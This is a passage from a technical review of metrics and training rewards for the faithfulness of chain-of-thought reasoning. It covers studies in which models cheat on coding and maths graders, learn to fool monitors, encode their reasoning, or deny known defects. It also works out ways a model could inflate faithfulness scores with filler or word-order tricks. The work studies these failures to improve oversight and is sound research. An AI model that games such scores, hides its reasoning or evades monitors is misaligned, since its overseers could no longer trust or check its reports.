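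Unlike L2X's code, which uses the position of a pixel as an arbitrary signal, these schemes highlight real evidence, such as words typical of positive reviews. EVAL-X correctly scores such words as predictive of the answer, but it can't show whether the program used them because it never queries the program. It therefore detects private codes but not highlights chosen afterwards to suit the answer.

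### Explanations that restate the answer

Explanations written in ordinary sentences can give away a model's answer by stating it. This can inflate scores on metrics based on simulatability, which is how well an observer can predict a model's answer with the help of its explanation. For example, an observer who reads "The answer is a refrigerator" can easily predict the answer but learns nothing about why the model chose it.

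Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a metric, LAS, that tries to discount this kind of leakage. The observer is a language model trained to predict another model's answers. It makes three predictions for each example: from the question alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. If it gets the answer right from the explanation alone, the explanation counts as leaking. LAS then takes the gain in accuracy from adding the explanation to the question, calculates it separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, and averages the two:

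LAS = ½ × (gain for leaking explanations + gain for non-leaking explanations).

Suppose 900 of 1,000 explanations leak the model's answer and raise the observer's accuracy by 10 points, while the other 100 lower it by 4. The average gain across all explanations is 8.6 points, but leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) is only 3 because it weights the two groups equally. This weighting prevents a model from scoring well just by leaking often.

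Leakage-adjusted simulatability also gives great weight to a few unusual examples, because it averages the scores for leaking and non-leaking explanations equally. Hase and colleagues estimated that human explanations leak the answer about 85% of the time on CoS-E, a set of common-sense questions, and 97% on e-SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. About 3% of the human explanations on e-SNLI therefore determine half of the score. The researchers do not regard leakage as a fault in itself, since a good explanation often makes the answer obvious. Crowdworkers seemed to agree, because whether an explanation leaked was the best predictor of how highly they rated it.

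Hase and colleagues also tried training models by rewarding explanations that helped the observer when it could see the question, and penalising those that let it predict the answer without the question. In one case this reduced leakage from 86% to 75%. But under the more stable of their two training methods, only one of the four changes in LAS was statistically significant.

*REV* takes a different approach. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, compare each explanation with a vacuous one that merely turns the question and answer into a statement. For the question "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?", the vacuous explanation is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." The score is the information that the real explanation adds:

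REV = log P(answer | explanation and vacuous statement) − log P(answer | vacuous statement).

An explanation that only restates the answer should score about zero. On ECQA, another set of common-sense questions, such vacuous explanations scored low on REV but high on LAS.

Chen and colleagues also applied REV to chains of thought from two older models, GPT-3 and LaMDA. GPT-3 answered 77% of the questions correctly and LaMDA 59%, but their average REV scores were close, at 0.92 and 0.99, because the reasoning mostly supported whatever answer the model gave, right or wrong. Reasoning can faithfully record a mistake, so this doesn't count against REV as a measure of faithfulness. A bigger problem is that REV's probabilities come from separate models trained on human explanations, so the scores show that the text supports the answer but not that GPT-3 or LaMDA used the text to reach it.

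*RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) criticises both metrics. LAS is undefined when every explanation leaks the answer. REV's vacuous statement already contains the answer, which can make an evaluator almost certain of it before receiving the real explanation. Even an excellent explanation can then remove little uncertainty.

*RORA* tries to remove the effect of the leak. Jiang and colleagues first train a small, simple model to predict answers from explanations alone, and find the words it relies on. They use a weak model because it is more likely to pick up giveaways than to follow reasoning. Another model then rewrites those words to suit each possible answer, so "The answer is True" may become "The answer is False", while the correct answer stays the same. They then train an evaluator on all the versions, with a penalty if its predictions work better on some versions than on others,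 so that it learns to ignore the words that changed. The score is the average rise in the log-probability of the correct answer from a model given only the question to this evaluator given both the question and the explanation.

The test used StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that take several steps to answer. One question is whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, and the human-written explanation is that he is a person, horses are bigger than people, and people can ride horses. The metrics use different scales, so scores can only be compared within a column.

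| Explanation | LAS | REV | RORA without its corrections | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written facts | 0.024 | −0.038 | 0.121 | 0.115 |
| The same facts plus a statement of the answer | undefined | 0.145 | 0.673 | 0.119 |
| Question and answer combined into a statement | 0.131 | −0.005 | 0.505 | 0.043 |
| Statement of the answer alone | undefined | 0.147 | 0.673 | 0.038 |

Without the corrections for leakage, the bare answer scores 0.673, more than five times as much as the human-written facts. That is close to the maximum for a question with two equally likely answers (ln 2, or about 0.693). Under RORA, the human-written facts score three times as much as the bare answer, and adding the answer to them makes almost no difference. The gap is much wider on ECQA, where human-written explanations score 1.30 and the bare answer scores 0.025.

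If RORA's penalty is set too high, the evaluator also ignores useful content, and every score falls towards zero. The method relies on a weak model to find the giveaways, so it might miss those that only a more capable model could recognise. Like LAS and REV, RORA measures how informative an explanation is but doesn't test whether the model that wrote the explanation depended on it.

### From explanations to chains of thought

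The off-distribution problem also affects chain-of-thought tests, but some more than others. A chain cut short after a complete sentence is less unusual as input than a review reduced to scattered words, because the model processes every unfinished version of the chain as it writes. Rows of dots, or reasoning with a sentence missing from the middle, are further from what the model normally processes.

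The wrapper's trick also works on chain-of-thought metrics, and a language model would not need a separate detector. The reasoning is part of its input, so it can respond differently when the reasoning is missing. In the pen problem, deleting the reasoning lowered the log-probability of 69 by 1.59. If training taught the model to give 69 a probability of only 0.01 whenever the reasoning was missing, the fall would be 4.58. The score would almost triple, although the model would write the same reasoning and give the same answer in normal use. Unlike ERASER's scores, a necessity score based on log-probabilities has no maximum.

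A chain of thought may also contain a private code, because the same model writes the text and reads it. L2X's code developed in a similar way, because its two networks trained together. Giving the reasoning to a separate model can help expose a code, since that model has not learned it. But as with EVAL-X, this cannot show what the original model relied on.

The methods for discounting leakage work poorly on chains of thought, because a chain of thought should end at or near the answer. "Taking away 15 leaves 69" gives away the answer and is also a necessary step in the calculation. LAS would classify almost every finished chain as leaking. REV would compare the reasoning with "Maya has 69 pens left", which already makes the answer nearly certain. RORA would have to rewrite the giveaway for every possible answer, which is practical for true-or-false questions but not when the answer could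 be any number. If RORA did discount the final step, it would discount part of the reasoning.

But a metric that does not discount leakage at all cannot distinguish working that leads to 69 from text that only states it. Both are sufficient for the answer, and "The answer is 69" can even score higher than the full working on the early-answering test. A reward for the mutual information between a model's reasoning and its output can be gamed in the same way, because the model can raise it by copying the output into the reasoning. One partial remedy is to cut the text just before the answer first appears and test what is left. That would leave the 84 pens in the working for the pen problem but nothing useful in the bare statement. This fails if the model states its answer first and justifies it afterwards, because the cut would remove the whole justification, including any steps the model actually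 used.

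## What models learn when they are rewarded for depending on their reasoning

Developers who want a model to rely on its written reasoning can add a faithfulness score to its training reward. One reason to do so is that the ordinary outcome reward often fails to make a model's answers depend on its reasoning. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained small models with an outcome reward on 40 kinds of puzzle, from rotating grids of numbers to small Sudokus. On 19 of the 40 tasks, the answers of their main model, Qwen2.5-3B, depended less on its reasoning after training than before.

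To find out why, the researchers trained a second set of models in the same way but told them to answer without reasoning. On tasks where the first model's reasoning had ended up both unimportant to its answer and uninformative to a reader, the models that answered directly did about five percentage points better on average. On the remaining tasks, the models that reasoned did 18 points better. In the first group, the model could learn to go straight from the question to the answer, and the reward gave it no incentive to do anything else. The most extreme case came from another model, Llama 3.2-3B, on a number-placing puzzle called futoshiki. By the end of training, its entire chain of thought was "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its instructions.

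Outcome rewards sometimes teach a model to use its reasoning. Dependence on the reasoning rose reliably on tasks where training raised accuracy by more than 50 points. It also rose on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, where accuracy went from 11% to 56%. The model presumably could not learn to do these tasks without writing out the steps.

### Causal importance and sufficiency

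Yu and colleagues measured dependence with a score they call Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), which is a finer version of early answering. They cut the reasoning after every token and read off the answer probability each time. If p_k is that probability after k tokens and p_T is the probability after the full text of T tokens, then

CIR = (1/T) × [JS(p_1, p_T) + JS(p_2, p_T) + … + JS(p_T, p_T)].

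JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probabilities are. With logarithms to base 2, it is 0 when they are equal and 1 when one is 0 and the other is 1. A CIR of zero means the model was as sure of its answer at the start of the reasoning as at the end.

To compute their other score, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), the researchers delete the answer wherever it appears in the reasoning and give the remaining text to a second model. They prompt this model for the answer twice, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two replies match and 0 otherwise. Despite its name, SR is closer to a test of completeness than of sufficiency. As written, the rule would also give a 1 to text so empty that the second model gives no answer either time. Vague reasoning nevertheless scored close to zero, so either such paired non-answers were rare or the researchers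 did not count them as matches.

They then added either CIR or SR to the outcome reward, measuring CIR at only ten cuts to save computation. Rewarding either score generally raised both, and accuracy stayed about the same as with the outcome reward alone. A model could game SR by copying the question into its reasoning, because a reader who wasn't given the question could then find it there. The team also measured a stricter version of SR that removes paraphrases of the question, and the gains remained. A language model judge found concrete steps and explicit calculations more often after training.

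A small number of worked examples also helped. On eight tasks where both scores had been near zero, the team first trained the model to imitate 64 solutions written by a stronger model, OpenAI's o3-mini, and then applied the outcome reward. CIR ended at around 0.4, compared with about 0.05 without the examples.

Reasoning steps can be concrete but still meaningless. One model trained with the CIR reward had to find how many swaps would make a string of 0s and 1s alternate. It described a standard programming method, printed two lists of 19 and 20 three-digit numbers without deriving any of them, and finished with "The answer is: 557". The lists were supposed to have an entry for each position in the string, and a string of about 20 digits cannot need hundreds of swaps. The team's formula gives the CIR bonus to wrong answers as well as right ones. This text looks well suited to earning it,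 because nothing before the last line indicates that the answer is 557.

### An incentive to withhold the answer

Judging from its formula, CIR should favor this kind of text, though Yu and colleagues did not test this. Once the text has made the answer clear, p_k is almost equal to p_T, so further tokens add almost nothing to the sum. They still increase T, which the sum is divided by, so they lower the score.

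Suppose that in the pen problem the model gives 69 a probability of 0.20 at the start, 0.70 after "7 boxes of 12 pens make 84 pens", and 1 after "Taking away 15 leaves 69". For simplicity, suppose also that the two sentences are equally long and that the probability changes only at the end of each. The divergence from the final probability is then 0.61 during the first sentence, 0.17 during the second, and zero afterwards.

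| Text | CIR |
|---|---|
| Filler that gives no clue, then "69" | about 0.61 |
| The two sentences of working | 0.39 |
| The same working, then an equally long check | 0.19 |

The filler scores highest because it keeps the answer improbable until the last moment. The working scores lower because it makes the answer clearer as it goes along, and checking the result halves its score. The outcome reward favours working and checking wherever they make the model right more often. But when the model answers a question equally well in all three styles, only the CIR bonus differs, and it favours the filler.

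### Shorter and emptier reasoning

In *CRoS*, Xiao Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how several rewards of this kind affect a model's writing. (Qinan Yu, a different researcher, led the study that introduced CIR.) They trained several versions of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, on puzzles about family and work relationships and puzzles about filling in a grid to match given sums. Each version received the outcome reward, and most also received a bonus based on one faithfulness score. Unlike the earlier team, they gave the bonus only for correct answers. They then tested each version on five kinds of puzzle it had not trained on.

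| Bonus | Accuracy on new puzzles | Average length in tokens | Hints acknowledged | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 37.0% | 1,331 | 20.2% | 10.6% |
| None (outcome reward only) | 41.8% | 1,890 | 18.8% | 13.9% |
| Early answering | 34.2% | 350 | 4.8% | 15.4% |
| CIR | 34.2% | 316 | 10.7% | 19.1% |
| Adding mistakes | 43.0% | 754 | 16.1% | 15.9% |
| SR | 43.8% | – | 13.3% | 10.6% |
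| Scrambling (CRoS) | 46.8% | 1,762 | 34.0% | 21.8% |

The two rewards based on cutting the text short, early answering and CIR, had the largest effect. Average length fell from 1,890 tokens to 350 under early answering and 316 under CIR. A few very long texts inflate the 1,890 average, but the median also fell, from 972 to 286 and 264. A judge model classed 52% of steps as informative under the outcome reward alone, 41% under early answering and 31% under CIR. Only 27% of the early-answering texts and 30% of the CIR texts explicitly derived the answer, compared with 74% for the team's own method.

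Their explanation is that a model can raise these scores by making its reasoning less informative. The early-answering bonus was the share of cuts to the reasoning that changed the model's answer. If a model guesses 69 without working it out, it will probably give another number when asked again, so its answer appears to depend heavily on the missing text. A model that can reliably work out 69 from part of the reasoning gets a smaller bonus. Restricting the bonus to correct answers does not prevent this, because it still favours correct answers that were lucky guesses.

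These results seem to conflict with the earlier finding that a CIR reward leaves accuracy unchanged and makes reasoning more concrete. Much of the conflict over accuracy comes from where each team measured it. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues trained and tested on the same kind of puzzle. In the later study too, the CIR version was nearly as accurate as the outcome-only version on the puzzles it had trained on, at 32.5% against 34.5%. The large loss appeared on new puzzles, and it depended on the training data. When the later team trained only on the grid puzzle, the CIR version reached 43.4% on new puzzles and the outcome-only version 39.2%. Truncation rewards can damage reasoning, but the evidence doesn't show that they always make a model less accurate.

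Rewarding a model for depending on its reasoning does not always increase that dependence. *Why2Speak* (2026) tried a truncation-based bonus on a model that decides whether to intervene or hold back. The model's dependence gap was 0.126 before training and 0.080 after, which the paper described as comparable.

Rewarding sensitivity to mistakes had a different side effect. This bonus is higher when an error planted in the reasoning changes the answer, so a model that notices and repairs errors gets a smaller bonus. Yu, Chen and colleagues counted words such as "wait" and "actually" as signs of self-correction, and found them in 18% of texts under the outcome reward and 12% under the mistakes reward. Exploration, measured as the share of steps that tried out a calculation, fell from 80% to 31% on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target.

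Adding mistakes as a test misjudges models that correct themselves, and using it as a reward teaches them to stop correcting themselves. Accuracy on new puzzles did not show this damage at first, as it was slightly higher than under the outcome reward alone. In a repeat with five times as many questions, it was slightly lower, at 41.9% against 43.6%.

The team also tried adding the SR reward to the others, since a reader cannot recover an answer from empty text. With CIR, this brought the average length back up to 1,376 tokens and raised accuracy on new puzzles to 38.2%, still below the accuracy with the outcome reward alone. With the adding-mistakes reward, it lengthened the texts but lowered accuracy from 43.0% to 39.6%.

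### Scrambling the steps

Yu, Chen and colleagues attribute these side effects to the fact that cutting text or planting errors changes the information in the reasoning. Their alternative, CRoS (Causality Reward on Scrambled CoTs), keeps every step and changes only the order. They treat each non-empty line as a step, shuffle the lines at random, and calculate

F = ℓ(original) − average of ℓ(shuffled).

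Here ℓ is the log-probability of the original answer, averaged over its tokens, given the question and that version of the reasoning. The average in F covers two shuffles. A large F means the answer becomes much less probable when the steps are out of order.

A shuffle that moved only one line would be a weak test, so the team set a minimum amount of disorder using Kendall's rank correlation. This is the number of pairs of steps still in their original order minus the number now reversed, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for the original order and −1 for the reverse, and the team looked for shuffles at or below 0.3. A four-step chain has six pairs, so at least three must be reversed to meet that threshold. The method excludes chains with fewer than four steps, including the two-sentence solution to the pen problem.

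The probabilities come from a copy of the model frozen before training, so the model being trained cannot raise F by learning to answer badly when its reasoning is disturbed. Using the frozen copy also makes it harder for the model to develop a private code.

During training, the model answers each question eight times. The team ranks the correct answers by F and gives them bonuses spaced evenly from −0.3 for the lowest to +0.3 for the highest, so five correct answers would receive −0.3, −0.15, 0, 0.15 and 0.3. The bonus improved accuracy only when it was based on ranks. Average accuracy across five levels of difficulty was 38.0% with the outcome reward alone and 34.5% with the raw scores as the bonus. With ranks at the same weight it was 39.8%, and with the smaller weight the team finally chose it was 41.3%. Ranking alone doesn't explain the improvement, because CIR with the same ranking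 and weight reached only 34.1%.

The scrambling reward probably improves accuracy, but by less than the headline figure suggests. On 500 new puzzles at the default difficulty, it reached 46.8%, five points more than the outcome reward alone. With 2,500 questions, the gap was only 1.3 points (44.9% against 43.6%), which is small enough to arise by chance in the choice of questions. Averaged over all five difficulty levels in the larger test, the lead was 1.7 points. On the same kind of average, a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma had a lead of three points. After training on five other games, the lead at the default difficulty was 0.2 points.

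The team also reports better reasoning, using a measure that counts an answer only if a judge model finds both the answer and the steps correct. With one attempt per question, 19.4% of answers passed under the scrambling reward and 18.8% under the outcome reward. But the scrambling reward also produced more correct answers overall, 45.8% compared with 44.2%. Correct answers were therefore no more likely to have sound steps under the scrambling reward (about 42%) than under the outcome reward (about 43%).

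### Admitting hints and following them

The strongest result for scrambling comes from a hint test. The team took questions the model had answered correctly, added a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and looked at the cases where the model switched to that answer. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 34.0% of these cases under scrambling, compared with 18.8% under the outcome reward and 4.8% under early answering. The early-answering figure is probably low partly because short texts have less room to mention anything. When only texts that named the source of the hint were counted, the figures were 26.0% for scrambling and 13.3% for the outcome reward.

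The correct answer to one question, the probability of getting exactly two heads in six coin flips, was 0.234375, but the hint gave 0.24609375. The model trained on the mistakes reward set up the right multiplication, wrote the hinted number as the result, and did not mention the hint. The model trained on scrambling calculated 0.234375, noted that the metadata suggested another answer, and then gave the hinted one. Both final answers were wrong, but a reader can see what went wrong in the second model's reasoning.

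The scrambling reward also made the model more likely to follow hints. It followed them 21.8% of the time (its sycophancy rate), the highest of any version and about twice the rate before training. The acknowledgement figures cover only the cases where a model followed a hint. If both rates refer to the same questions, multiplying the sycophancy rate by the share of those cases the model didn't acknowledge gives a rough estimate of how often it followed a hint *without* saying so. This is about 14% for scrambling (21.8% × 66.0%) and 11% for the outcome reward (13.9% × 81.2%). On this estimate, someone reading the reasoning to catch hidden influences would miss more of them in the scrambling model, despite its better acknowledgement score.

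Jia and colleagues found a similar result when they trained models to repair faulty code. They rewarded the models for passing visible tests, which a model could also pass by storing the expected outputs in a lookup table. Their changes to the training made this cheating visible in the reasoning but didn't stop it. Unlike in the scrambling study, their main aim was to make the answer draw on the prompt through the reasoning.

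Refusals also fell on three sets of questions that a model should decline to answer. The scrambling version declined 64.9%, 4.0% and 47.1% of the time, compared with 68.7%, 7.6% and 50.7% for the outcome-only version. Yu, Chen and colleagues suggest that a model that relies more on its reasoning may write an answer there when it should refuse, and then repeat that answer in its reply. They think this may be an inherent drawback of rewarding dependence accurately. Their explanation assumes that the scrambling score measures dependence.

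### Whether order measures dependence

As evidence that the position of the answer in the reasoning affects faithfulness scores, the team inserted a sentence revealing the answer at different positions and left everything else unchanged. The early-answering score ranged from 0.25 to 0.68 depending on the position, and the adding-mistakes score from 0.36 to 0.54. The scrambling score ranged only from 0.07 to 0.12, which the team takes to mean that it is less sensitive to changes in content.

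But these scores are on different scales. The early answering and adding mistakes scores are proportions of changed answers, which run from 0 to 1, while the scrambling score is a difference in log-probability with no upper limit. The scrambling score rose by a factor of 1.7 from its lowest value, compared with 1.5 for adding mistakes and 2.7 for early answering. Its absolute size doesn't affect training, since the bonus depends only on ranks. The stability is explained by the fact that shuffling never removes the inserted sentence, so the answer stays readable wherever that sentence starts out.

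A more serious problem is that a model can depend completely on its reasoning without depending on the order of the lines. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) shuffled the lines of reasoning from three larger models and made each model answer immediately. The maths questions came from the American competition AIME, and the coding questions from programming contests.

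| Model | Maths, no reasoning | Maths, original order | Maths, shuffled | Code, original order | Code, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.0% | 78.0% | 78.0% | 55.9% | 46.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 4.0% | 91.3% | 90.9% | 50.3% | 43.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.0% | 88.7% | 89.7% | 63.5% | 61.0% |

OLMo got none of the maths questions right without the reasoning, but putting the lines of the reasoning in random order didn't lower its accuracy. A score based on scrambling could therefore be close to zero even though the model needed the reasoning. Order mattered more for code.

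Part of the reason is that a finished chain usually states its answer, which a model can find anywhere in the text. But when the researchers masked the answer wherever it appeared, GPT-OSS's accuracy on maths fell to 73.3%, and shuffling the masked text lowered it only to 71.3%. Accuracy is a coarser measure than the log-probability used in the scrambling score, so it could miss small effects of order. Ranking would turn any such effects into full-sized bonuses, whatever caused them.

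Order does seem to matter when a model learns to write reasoning. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) trained models on worked solutions and found that accuracy declined sharply as more of the steps were out of order. A model writing a chain produces each step from the ones before it. The scrambling score tests only how a model reads a finished chain, when every step is available at once.

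Some steps can also swap places without breaking the logic. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) represents a chain as a graph that links each step to the smallest set of earlier steps needed to derive it. If Maya also bought 4 boxes of 10 pencils, the steps that calculate 84 pens and 40 pencils could come in either order before a step that adds them. Random shuffling mixes harmless swaps like this with swaps that put a conclusion before the steps it depends on. A chain that combines several independent facts may therefore score lower than one in which each step depends on the previous one, even though its answer depends on the steps just as much.

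Liu and colleagues compared the order a model had chosen with other orders that preserved the same graph. They ranked the orders by an unfaithfulness score they devised, from 0 for the most faithful order to 1 for the least. The model's own order averaged between 0.36 and 0.52, near the middle of the ranking. The comparison covers only logically valid orders, so it doesn't show how much a random shuffle would lower the answer's probability.

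Their unfaithfulness score comes closer to measuring what the scrambling test is meant to measure. For each step and for the answer, the score compares how much the model's predictions change when it is given the earlier steps that the graph marks as needed with how much they change again when it is also given the other earlier steps. Unfaithfulness is the second change as a share of the total. To test the score, the researchers told a model that an expert had endorsed its answer and instructed it not to mention this. The unfaithfulness of the final answer rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on MATH questions, and in one published example the score rose although the visible derivation remained valid. The score relies on another language model to draw the graph, but three different models drew very similar graphs.

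Faithfulness has proved hard to improve by training. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on its own correct solutions, and average unfaithfulness rose from 17.3% to 19.8%. A version designed to reduce unfaithfulness ended at 19.7%, a difference well within the margin of error. They had more success removing steps that do not lead to the answer. Deleting these from finished chains changed accuracy by no more than half a point in eight of ten comparisons, and training on the shortened chains made the model write fewer of them. But a check written after the result is often such a step, because the answer does not follow from it. Training a model to omit these steps could therefore discourage checking, much as CIR would.

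### Text that could inflate the scrambling score

A model could raise its scrambling score by writing text that makes sense in only one order. Nobody has reported a model doing this, and the examples here are inferences from the formula. "84 − 15 = 69" can be understood anywhere in a chain, so it adds little to the score. "Subtract the second number from the previous result" is less clear to a reader, but it depends on the step before it, so shuffling disrupts it more. A model could also propose several wrong answers before settling on the right one, because a wrong answer may come last in a shuffled version. Real self-correction has the same form, which may be why the scrambling reward preserved more exploration than the mistakes reward did. The score would not distinguish real self-correction from errors staged to raise it.

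The rule that every line counts as a step offers an even cheaper method. Suppose a model answers the pen problem with these four lines:

- It is not
- 72
- but
- 69

Exchanging the second and fourth lines gives "It is not 69 but 72". That puts three of the six pairs in the wrong order, which is enough for the shuffle to count. The frozen model would probably find 69 likely after the original and unlikely after the shuffled version, so the text could earn a high score without containing any working. The models that Yu, Chen and colleagues trained had not adopted this trick after 300 rounds of training, since 74% of their texts explicitly derived the answer. Longer training or a larger bonus would give a model more opportunity to find such tricks.

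## What happens when reasoning is rewarded for predicting the answer

Rewards for dependence are based on whether a model's answer changes when someone alters its reasoning. Developers can instead reward sufficiency, which is how predictable the reasoning makes the answer. Models then have a reason to state the answer outright instead of withholding it until the end, as CIR encouraged.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, reward the mutual information between a model's reasoning and its output. Suppose someone knows the question and has to guess what the model will answer. The mutual information is how much that person's uncertainty falls, on average, when they also read the reasoning. With P, C and A standing for the prompt, the reasoning and the answer, and H for uncertainty, as before,

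I(A; C | P) = H(A | P) − H(A | P, C).

In the pen problem, suppose half of the model's attempts end in 69 and the other half in 59, because the model sometimes writes 74 for 84. The uncertainty about the answer before reading the chain of thought is ln 2, or 0.693. If the chain says only "The answer is 69" or "The answer is 59", and the model always repeats that number as its final answer, reading the chain removes all the uncertainty. The score is then 0.693, the highest possible for this mix of answers. If the model instead writes out its working, and its final answer matches the number it reached 98% of the time, some uncertainty remains and the score is 0.595, lower than when the chain only states the answer.

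If the model answers 69 every time, there is no uncertainty to remove, and every text scores zero.

### Why predictable answers might help a monitor

Anwar and colleagues want to help monitors, models that read another model's reasoning to look for misbehaviour such as cheating on a coding task. They assume the monitor is looking for some property of the output. Reasoning that carries no information about the output can't reveal that property. More precisely, reading the reasoning can raise an ideal monitor's accuracy by at most √(2I), where I is the information the reasoning carries about the property beyond what the prompt gives.

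That information is only part of what the reasoning carries about the output. The rest might concern variable names or formatting, so an increase in the total doesn't guarantee an increase in the part the monitor needs. Anwar and colleagues link the two by assuming that training only adds information to the reasoning. Extra information never makes an ideal reader more uncertain on average, so under this assumption no property would become harder to predict and at least one would become easier.

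The reward does not enforce this assumption. A model could delete a sentence admitting that it will cheat, add three about variable names, and still raise its score. The researchers acknowledge that training may remove information as well as add it, and treat the benefit to real monitors as something to test.

### Scoring one attempt against the others

Calculating the mutual information exactly would require averaging over every chain of thought the model might write. The researchers instead have the model attempt each question 16 times. They take the answer from one attempt and compare its probability after that attempt's reasoning with its average probability after all 16 chains:

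score = ln P(a | p, c) − ln [average of P(a | p, cₖ) over the 16 chains].

If eight attempts state 69 in their reasoning and give it as their answer, and the other eight do the same with 59, every attempt scores ln 1 − ln 0.5 = 0.693, as before. The maximum score is ln 16, or about 2.77, which an attempt reaches when its answer has probability 1 given its own reasoning and 0 given each of the other 15 chains.

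The score therefore favours unusual answers. If 15 attempts correctly state 69 and one states 59, the wrong answer scores 2.77 and each right answer scores only 0.065. The full reward limits this effect by capping the score and adding it to an ordinary task reward. The researchers also divide the score by output length so that long outputs have no advantage.

The reward was tested on three tasks that a model could cheat on. In a Python task (MBPP), the model could pass the two visible tests by storing their expected outputs. In a maths task (BigMath), the grader accepted any negative number as correct. In the third, the model translated mathematical statements into the formal language Lean, and the grader checked only that the result compiled, so a trivial statement would pass. Some versions of the model were also rewarded for convincing a monitor that they weren't cheating.

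| Task | Cheating, task reward only | With monitor reward | With monitor and information rewards | Monitor accuracy in the last case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 95.7% | 72.0% | 11.9% | 88.9% |
| Maths | 99.1% | 96.9% | 1.3% | 94.3% |
| Lean | 85.1% | 98.4% | 25.8% | 51.2% |

Cheating drops sharply with the information reward. In the maths task, models without this reward often wrote sensible working and then gave an unrelated negative number. The working did not predict that number, so an information reward discourages this. Announcing the cheat would have made the number predictable but alerted the monitor, whereas solving the problem satisfied both rewards.

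The monitor accuracies are less impressive, because always reporting "no cheating" would have been right about 88.1% of the time on Python, 98.7% on maths and 74.2% on Lean. The real monitor barely beat that on Python and did worse on the other two. These results show that the model cheated less, but they give little evidence of how well its reasoning exposed the remaining cheating.

### Copying the output

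Anwar and colleagues raise the concern that a model might copy its output into its reasoning. Under their definition of monitoring, this would not count as a failure, because a complete copy reveals every property of the output. But the copy would add no information for a monitor that could already read the output, and it would not explain the output to a person.

To check for copying, they compared models trained with the information reward with models trained on a reward that could not be cheated. In the Python task, no chain contained the complete output under either reward. In the maths task, 76% of chains contained it under the information reward and 84% under the other, since maths working normally ends with the answer. The information reward led to a higher rate only in Lean, where 53% of chains contained the complete output, compared with none under the other reward.

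The researchers regard the Lean copies as drafts. The median copy began 57.9% of the way through the reasoning, and the model sometimes revised them. Deleting all copied passages changed monitor accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points on any task. This is weak reassurance on Lean, where the monitor did worse than always answering "no cheating" would have, even with the copies in place.

They suggest that models didn't copy more because language models already tend to reason step by step, and because the output is not fully settled while a model is still writing its reasoning. They add that comparing attempts makes the score harder to inflate, since repeating an answer gets no reward when the other chains predict the same answer. That is true, but good reasoning gets no reward in that case either. When attempts differ, a bare statement of the answer is what distinguishes one chain from another.

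A further experiment tested whether a model would copy more if its prompt described the reward. The researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on graduate-level science questions (GPQA). With an ordinary prompt, 3.8% of its chains contained the answer at least twice. This rose to 55.1% when the prompt explained that the evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable. With a prompt that described the formula and how to exploit it, the figure was 26.0%. It was 2.0% when a model with that same prompt received just the task reward.

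A judge model found deliberate gaming in only about 1% of cases, and the researchers say the copying did not meaningfully affect the score. But the average score was 26% higher with the first explanatory prompt than with the ordinary one (0.0642 against 0.0509), and judges rated the reasoning as slightly less complete. The model still showed its working, but it repeated its answer with little prompting.

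### Codes that only the model can read

The score uses the model's own probabilities, so it can also reward reasoning that nobody else understands. If a model has learned that "blue kettle" means 69, those words predict its answer perfectly.

Anwar and colleagues tried to provoke such a code by rewarding small models for solving equations such as 32u + 4 = 3044 while convincing a monitor that they would fail. Without the information reward, a model with 3 billion parameters left steps out of its reasoning, which fooled the monitor but reduced the model's accuracy from nearly 100% to about 60%. With the information reward, the model stopped trying to fool the monitor in one of five runs and wrote clear working. In three runs, it partly fooled the monitor, sometimes by planting mistakes that it then ignored. In the remaining run, the reasoning became heavily encoded and received by far the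 highest information score, but the model could no longer solve the equations reliably.

The researchers propose calculating the score with another model's probabilities instead, but they did not test this.

### Repairing damaged reasoning

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) later used the information score for training, without a task reward or a monitor, and made two changes. They stopped rewarding differences among the most informative quarter of attempts, so that training would concentrate on the others. They also penalised the model if its outputs after a chain of thought moved too far from what the original model would have produced after the same text. This penalty discourages the model from giving existing words new, private meanings.

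They first damaged the reasoning of three models in different ways, then tried to repair it.

Training GPT-OSS-120B to write less lowered a judge's rating of its reasoning on GPQA from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The rating combined how complete the reasoning was with how easily a person could follow it. The paper's method recovered 56% of the loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On two other sets of questions, it recovered 42% and 24%. According to the paper's summary, the method recovers "most or all" of what the models had lost, but these figures don't support that. A simple reward for longer reasoning did about as well here.

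**Reasoning trained to fool a monitor.** The second model, Qwen2.5-7B, cheated on 86.3% of its Python tasks, and a monitor caught only 1.4% of the cheating. After the repair, the model cheated on 26.6% of tasks and the monitor caught 37.4% of the cheating, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Rewarding length instead produced equally long chains on average, but the monitor caught only 3.9% of the cheating.

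The researchers trained a third model on invented documents about concealing product defects, which also described a monitor and a threat of shutdown. The model denied known defects 55.6% of the time, and a monitor caught 39.5% of the denials. The repair lowered the denial rate to 24.5%, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the remaining denials.

The second and third results measure how much of the remaining misbehaviour the monitor caught, which makes them stronger evidence than the monitor accuracies in the earlier paper. An intervention on the Python models also suggests that the repaired reasoning affected the output. The damaged model wrote fully correct code 12.0% of the time when given its own reasoning and 47.6% of the time when given the repaired model's reasoning.

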